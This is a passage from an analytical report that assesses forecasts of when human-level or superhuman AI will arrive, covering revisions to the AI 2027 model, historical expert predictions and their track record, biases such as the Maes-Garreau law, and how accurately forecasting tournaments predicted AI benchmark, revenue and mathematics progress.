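The postponement in the winter of 2025–26 came mainly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median assumptions, the date for a superhuman coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone. The old model implied that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate of software progress, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated AI's contribution in the stages between present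 systems and the superhuman coder. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments require. Other changes to the assumptions, partly in response to new data, added another year.

*AI 2027* met with scepticism from the start. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, who called the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He was objecting to the story more than to any step in the calculation. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the original timelines forecast, disagreed more specifically. It put the superhuman coder in 2032 because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow development. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) recounts that Kokotajlo and Lifland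 moved towards the company's forecast during 2025 and then moved back. By April 2026, FutureSearch had moved its own forecast only to 2031.

That spring, METR's results for new models showed the fast trend since 2024 continuing. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgement about what one model's performance meant, and METR's measurements could not establish which threshold was right. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

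In August, Lifland and colleagues conceded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the model, since nobody knew the right threshold and people disagreed about the shape of the curve. They gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtracted 1 and assumed the remainder grows exponentially.

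Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The weakest input is the estimate of present uplift. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in a survey, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 4, with a doubling time of 3.5 months derived from the staff surveys, the calculation gives May 2027. Starting from 1.04, with Kokotajlo's five months, it gives spring 2030.

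The authors also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizon gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and he used the same model of growth in effective compute to convert each into a date. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of this kind as rigorously as climate models are tested, and compare the models' predictions with what happens.

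Lifland and colleagues used METR's November report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulations that matched the estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher among those was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because many of the remaining simulations had been accelerating too steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

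Discarding nearly all of a model's simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right structure and the measurement is accurate. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also a reason to doubt both. The analysis reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong with the model, and it came with a warning that it was hurried and might contain errors. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He thought METR had largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own pace, so forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier.

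The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI's contribution was closer to 1.2, many of the discarded simulations would fit the evidence again, and those mostly put the superhuman AI researcher later than 2027.

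## Which years have public figures named, and what became of them?

Of the years that well-known people predicted for human-level AI, all those that have passed were too early, at least on the stricter definitions. This is weaker evidence against forecasters than it looks, because until AGI exists, a predicted year can only fail by being too early. Someone who predicted 2100 in 1965 cannot have failed yet. The record shows more about how people choose and revise their years, and some of its most famous quotations are misdated or disputed.

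### Dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed predictions often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what employers would use them for, and his prediction about what they could do was wrong by either deadline.

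The British mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, revised his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within a century, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would exist before 2000, and by 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970. Good was unusually careful for his time in stating ranges and a condition, but even the latest year in his ranges, 2004, has passed.

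The most extreme early date may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The article was unreliable in other ways. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot in California, could travel about the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher on the project said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

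Minsky did publish two milder forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967, he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The usual source for the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction is a 1988 quotation in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, in which he expects computers to have humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to Muehlhauser, Moravec reached his dates by extending the trend in computing power to the estimated power of a human brain, the method Kurzweil later used. The Archive judges that the hardware arrived on schedule but the abilities did not. The website needs checking, however, because it also prints Minsky's disputed quotation without mentioning his denial.

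The same website counts the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as wrong since 2023, because in March 1993 he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". Vinge knew that enthusiasts had already spent thirty years predicting AI within thirty years, so he also gave specific dates. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes him as saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left.

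Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his claim for the end of 2025 as missed, though "within two years" extended into 2026. The list comes from AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous project that uses language models to check its verdicts. In May 2026, NDTV summarised his 2024 remark as a forecast of AGI "within the next two years", although the original two years were almost over.

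Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made his best-known dated prediction in 2016, when he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists immediately. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger records the prediction as a miss, using whether AI had displaced radiologists as its criterion. That is a fair test of Hinton's advice about training, but the size of the workforce doesn't show whether deep learning became better at the job within five years.

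AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and found only one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It deliberately records the loudest predictions, so this result doesn't show how often people in the field are right.

Early researchers may have been less optimistic as a group than these quotations suggest. Most early AI publications give no date, according to Muehlhauser, and sceptics had less reason to give one. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. His forecast held up, so it does not appear in collections of failed predictions.

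### What living forecasters say

The table lists years named by people who are still making or defending their forecasts. If someone gave a number of years rather than a calendar year, the table keeps that form.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Year named | What should exist by then | How the year has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 2025, or within two years | AI smarter than the smartest human | Later, to the end of 2026 |
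| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | 2028 | Superintelligence | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Reported in May 2026 | About 2027 | AI better than people at almost everything | Later during 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AGI | Earlier, from 5–10 years away in December 2025 and about 2030 in May 2026 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Better than even chance before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" | – |
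| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | 2021 | Deep learning better than radiologists | Date passed |
| Yann LeCun | Listed in September 2026 | About a decade away | Human-level AI | – |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade away | AGI | – |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 and since | 2029 and 2045 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | Years unchanged |

These people are hard to rank from early to late because their definitions differ, as the definitions column shows. Altman's 2028 is for superintelligence, although NDTV treats it as a date for AGI, and Legg's term seems to set a lower bar than the others. None of the company heads gave a probability for his year, so readers cannot tell whether a date such as 2028 is his median, his most likely year or the earliest he considers plausible.

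Hassabis changed his estimate the most. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said two to three years and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That range runs into late 2029, so the headline gives only its early end. The middle of his range moved more than four years earlier in ten months. Tom's Guide links his growing confidence to progress in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps. In an April 2026 interview, he had still listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved.

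Amodei's predicted date has sometimes moved later as time passed. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it "suspicious" that he had predicted something very like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. Two remarks are not much evidence of a habit, and a forecaster who learns that progress is slower than expected should postpone the date. But if a forecaster always says "two to three years", the prediction can never be checked against a fixed date.

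Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his estimate in a podcast interview on 17 October 2025. FutureSearch (2025) contrasted his "much longer timelines" with *AI 2027*, which the same podcast had featured six months earlier.

### When forecasters moved together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts made between 2023 and April 2026. It leaves out most famous people because they rarely give precise dates or update them. It includes forecasters who had published at least two dated estimates with ranges, among them Kokotajlo, Lifland, Hassabis, Amodei and the users of Metaculus. It treats all the forecasts as predicting when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, which FutureSearch admits is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters.

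Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the group moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, as did Hassabis in October and the AI Futures Project in November.

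FutureSearch connects the three phases to the companies making news at the time, first OpenAI, then xAI, Meta and Google, and then Anthropic. This is a loose description made afterwards, and the chart rounds the forecasts to four dates, so it cannot show which event changed anyone's mind. The group's members also see the same new models and read one another's work, so their moving together is much weaker evidence than if ten people had reached the same conclusion separately.

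The reversals show that the forecasters were not simply postponing AGI by a year each year, and that a consensus can be short-lived. In December 2025, most of the group's recent revisions had moved their medians later. By April 2026, all of the recent revisions had moved them earlier.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

People joke that human-level AI has been 20 years away since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database from the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two researchers there had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong converted each timeline into a single year, using the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

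The predictions often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had looked ahead by much the same pattern of years. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during that person's career.

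The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, an often-repeated finding that was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public database had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction *relied on* expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that there had been an error.

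Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field and calculated how many fell 10 to 25 years ahead, a wider range than before:

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups looked alike before the correction, but in the corrected data, researchers who work specifically on general intelligence named a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse but thought the cluster remained in every group except "others". People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference does not show that AGI researchers know more.

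AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a separate cleaning of the data. The project removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that the original collection had missed, leaving 65. AI Impacts also changed how it converted words into years. Armstrong's rule used the midpoint of a range, so "within 100 years" counted as 50 years away and "in 100 years" as 100, though the speakers may mean almost the same thing. The median date after which forecasters thought AI more likely than not was 2037 under the new rules, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's.

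AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI, and predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. If all the forecasters had a particular year in mind, such as 2045, the wait would have fallen by one year for every year that passed. The results fit the joke that AI always stays the same number of years away, but most of the predictions came from a single twenty-year period, which is too short to test it well. Six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest, and all six gave a wait below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times.

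The cluster might also reflect the views of a few social circles. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions to the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who searched for predictions worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. A search among ordinary machine-learning researchers might have found a different pattern.

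### Do people expect AI just before they die?

Another suspicion is that forecasters hope AI will save them from death and choose their dates accordingly. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named this idea after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the years when people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers with the years when they would turn 70. The two matched in every case, according to a colleague's later account, but Maes did not keep the data.

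Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, that most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates within the predictor's lifetime. His evidence was weak. About half of the singularity predictions he collected met this condition, and only on the assumption that everyone lived to 100.

The MIRI data do not support the law for human-level AI. Assuming everyone lives to 80, 31 of the 65 predictions for which this could be calculated fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 fell after it, so even the loose version narrowly fails. Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version, that people predict a date close to their own death. Of 55 predictions, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, compared with about 18% if predictions were spread evenly over sixty years.

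If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 70-year-old would expect it much sooner than a 30-year-old, and the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be strongly negative. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

Maes had studied a different technology. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the effect might exist for mind uploading or the singularity, which some people expect to save them personally, but not for human-level AI, which would not in itself keep anyone alive. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it with data that still exist. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so his case fits the law only if we assume a lifetime of 100 years, as Kelly generously does, rather than 80. Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't involve hope: people find it hard to imagine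 the world after their own death, so they place the events they can imagine before it.

### How well has Kurzweil done?

The 2045 date carries authority partly because of Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Bill Gates called him the best at predicting the future of AI. It also reports that Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, though some independent estimates were much lower.

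A forecaster who grades his own predictions can decide what a vague sentence meant and how much credit a half-correct prediction deserves. For example, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a $1,000 computer would be approximately equal to a human brain by 2019. At Epoch AI's chip prices, $1,000 bought that much computing power in about 2024 by the lowest brain estimate Kurzweil mentions, but won't until about 2035 by his usual estimate. The prediction was therefore about five or 16 years late, depending on the estimate, though a lenient scorer might still call it essentially right.

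He also expected computers to pass the Turing test routinely by 2019, but they did not. His better-known date for the test is 2029, which AI Forecast Ledger rates as on track. The success of language models since 2022 has made that date look far more reasonable than it did to most people in 2005.

Neither score is strong evidence about Kurzweil's prediction for 2045. In 2010 he could only grade predictions about the years up to then, and someone can be good at predicting consumer technology a decade ahead without being able to date a singularity 40 years ahead. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, that would be a real success for him.

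### Who gains from an early or a late date?

People who need money for AI research have a reason to say that success is close. The MIT researcher Patrick Winston admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers were "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The heads of today's AI companies also have to attract investors and staff, so the commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recommends treating their statements as weak evidence. But they know about unreleased systems, so ignoring their statements altogether would mean losing information.

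Attention can motivate predictions even from people with nothing to sell. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, who had answered a question instead of volunteering an opinion. It concluded that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, although only about half of the surveys showed this clearly. In one survey the dates were 23 years later, and in another they were two years earlier. People with surprising views are more likely to publish them, so public predictions would lean early even if nobody exaggerated.

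According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. He was talking about his tone, and did not say that he had chosen an earlier year than he believed.

Researchers have also avoided publishing dates out of caution. After the early forecasts failed, few experts discussed human-level AI as a realistic prospect. Muehlhauser reports that the search behind the MIRI database found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992. At a panel discussion in 1984, senior researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. Because sounding too hopeful could damage the field, researchers' silence in those years is poor evidence of what they expected.

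Concern about safety can also skew public predictions toward later dates, if people who expect AGI soon keep quiet about it. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that talking openly would persuade others to start building AI but not convince them that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of the meeting, and he does not name the participants.

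Nobody has measured how much any of these motives shifts an individual's date. That would require comparing what people say publicly with what they say in private or bet on. The closest substitute is to check whether company heads revise their dates differently from people with no company to finance. On FutureSearch's chart, they did not. Amodei postponed his date in 2025, and so did Metaculus's users. Fundraising may explain why company heads name earlier years than most researchers do, but not why they postponed their dates in 2025.

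## How accurate have systematic AI forecasts been?

In an organised forecast, the organisers set the question and the date, record every answer and settle the result by a published rule, whereas public figures choose what to predict and can leave the wording vague. Since 2022, most groups in organised forecasts have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, while forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests have been both too high and too low. All the forecasts settled so far covered only a few years, and none was about the arrival of AGI.

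### Eighteen months of scores

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some he made as a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The table combines his figures with the institute's own. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a full year at its current rate.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Todd | Result |
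|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Close to experts | 31% | 27% | Probably 32% | 41% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Close to experts | 75% | 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | – | 14% | – | 23% | At least 33% so far |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
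| AI-assisted share of US work hours, 2025 | – | 4% | – | – | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | – | – | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The evidence for underestimation is much stronger in some rows than in others.

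It is strongest for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. Even there, the experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was reasonable. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the actual score was within the range that expert thought fairly likely. The longer-range forecasts were much too low. For the end of 2030, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93%, and AI systems passed that level more than four years early.

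Todd writes that his 32% forecast was for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. His figure is almost the same as the experts' for 2025, so he probably means that year. If so, his forecast was about nine points too low rather than more than 60.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports survey answers from November and December 2025, when the median expert expected a score of 33% on the hard problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025, while the institute says only that the final figure will be at least 33%. A reader noted in a comment below the institute's article that the hard set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem is worth almost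 seven percentage points. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the error could be three problems or six.

Todd also lists METR's time horizon among the forecasts that AI beat in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, however, METR published the result on 8 May, and at 3 hours and 6 minutes it was above the public's median forecast but below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The forecasts of those two groups will probably prove too low, since more than seven months of 2026 remained. The longest known horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so it doubled while the panel was still answering.

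The figures for AI-assisted work are the least convincing evidence of underestimation. The experts saw a starting level of 2%, taken from an early version of a study, so they thought their forecast of 4% meant a doubling. Murphy and colleagues report that a later version put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and they use the midpoint, 4.1%. The rise from that midpoint to 5.7% is about 40%, so the experts may have overestimated growth even though the level they forecast was too low.

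Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, though it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% if scores grow by a constant factor.

His list is not a random sample, because he wrote it to answer the charge that AI was overhyped and chose the examples after seeing the results. Four of the six rows concern mathematics or programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train their systems to improve.

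### The same error in 2022

A larger and older set of forecasts shows the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. Four of them asked about AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is how likely the two groups had thought the results that occurred:

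| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But a single cause, such as faster general progress in language models, could produce all four. If they always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The forecasts would still have missed badly, but even good forecasters sometimes miss by that much.

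Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement among forecasting experts about how to interpret past underestimates of AI progress. Some regard the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated error and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method fails for AI. Superforecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger systems, have done better, though in most fields that approach does worse. AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions have also underestimated AI progress.

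The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and assuming that the current trend continues. The median of their answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. This doesn't prove that extrapolation is the best method for AI, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

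Earlier groups had a more mixed record. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, which found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts that 352 researchers gave AI Impacts in 2016 for 32 specific milestones. Six years later, those forecasts looked "just right" overall. AI had learned to use language sooner than the researchers expected, but progress in robotics and games had been slower, and no machine could yet fold laundry properly. Forecasters have therefore only recently begun to underestimate AI across the board, and they may not continue to do so.

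### A survey that came close

The people who answered AI Digest's survey on the year 2025 did better than most. Of the 421 respondents, half expected HLMI by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
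|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

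The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but many respondents answered after OpenAI reported a jump from 2% to 24% with its o3 model. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates these answers from the earlier ones. By the end of 2024, only weeks after those earlier answers, o3 had already exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2025.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, even though the group expected AI to advance very quickly. The starting figure was out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic together already earned about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. The outdated figure explains only about a fifth of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold.

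People who overestimated how quickly the public would start to worry about AI also underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Even forecasters who expect AI to have large effects can be wrong about which come first.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

The largest forecasting error may have been in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. The example was a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven of these in 2000, and mathematicians have solved only one.

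In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October it had claimed hundreds of further results on open problems. Nobody has independently verified the Navier–Stokes solution, and Todd notes that verification could take several years. If the solution is correct, the survey's median forecast was 28 years too late.

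Other forecasters gave higher odds, but still low ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters still gave only 5% for the whole of 2026 when asked that summer.

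Some of the low probabilities may reflect the prize rules more than doubts about AI. The Clay institute must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and its only award so far took more than seven. Murphy and colleagues report that many panelists who gave a low probability mentioned this delay. These panelists could be right that no prize will be awarded by 2027, even if OpenAI's solution is correct.

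Other panelists made claims about AI itself. One mathematician wrote that the systems of the time could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do the creative work these problems required. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics had reason to discount that statement because the company had a commercial interest, and they would have the same reason to wait for a check of OpenAI's proof.

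Other mathematicians' use of AI provides evidence independent of that proof. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase could come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI, but the way mathematicians work is already changing greatly, decades before the survey's median.

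### How *AI 2027* has fared

Most of the events in *AI 2027* are still to come, but the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has compared the early part with what happened. It estimates that the world has moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Todd cites this estimate and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. If that pace continued from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the superhuman coders it places in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028.

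The scenario underestimated AI revenue and overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers, errors that partly cancel out in an average. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The AI Futures Project explains the overestimate by noting that METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project now thinks AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as the scenario had assumed for early 2025.

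That delay matters more than the revenue error because everything later in the scenario depends on AI's help with research. Yet the grade mainly covers a period in which human researchers still did most of the work. Real progress could match the scenario until 2026 and then fall far behind it in 2027 if AI research needs more human judgement or computing power than the authors assumed. Progress could also overtake the scenario, and the authors moved their dates earlier again because of the METR report of November 2026.

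### Jobs and growth

Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd also predicted this, writing that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This counts in their favour, but anyone who had ignored AI would have made the same forecast.

Some changes are also hidden in the totals. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from spending on equipment and software, so it is not evidence that AI had made other businesses more productive. They also cite evidence that companies are hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at 15 large technology companies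 in 2023 and have since fallen to 7%. Forecasters disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

LEAP's experts expect AI to slow the growth of white-collar jobs in the United States. Their median forecast is growth of 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the previous trend continued. A quarter of them expect a loss of more than 4%. These forecasts can't be checked until the end of 2030.

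Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as slowly as people with long timelines predict. The modest share of work hours that involve AI supports his view, although AI revenue contradicts it. A small number of heavy users, such as programmers, paying for most of the AI could explain both trends.

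### From test scores to a date for AGI

Forecasts become less reliable as they look further ahead, partly because errors about speed compound. The AI Digest respondents who expected revenue to triple were off by a factor of about 1.6 after one year. Repeating that error each year for five years would put them off by a factor of about ten. LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts failed in the same way, with tolerable accuracy after a few months but badly wrong predictions for 2030.

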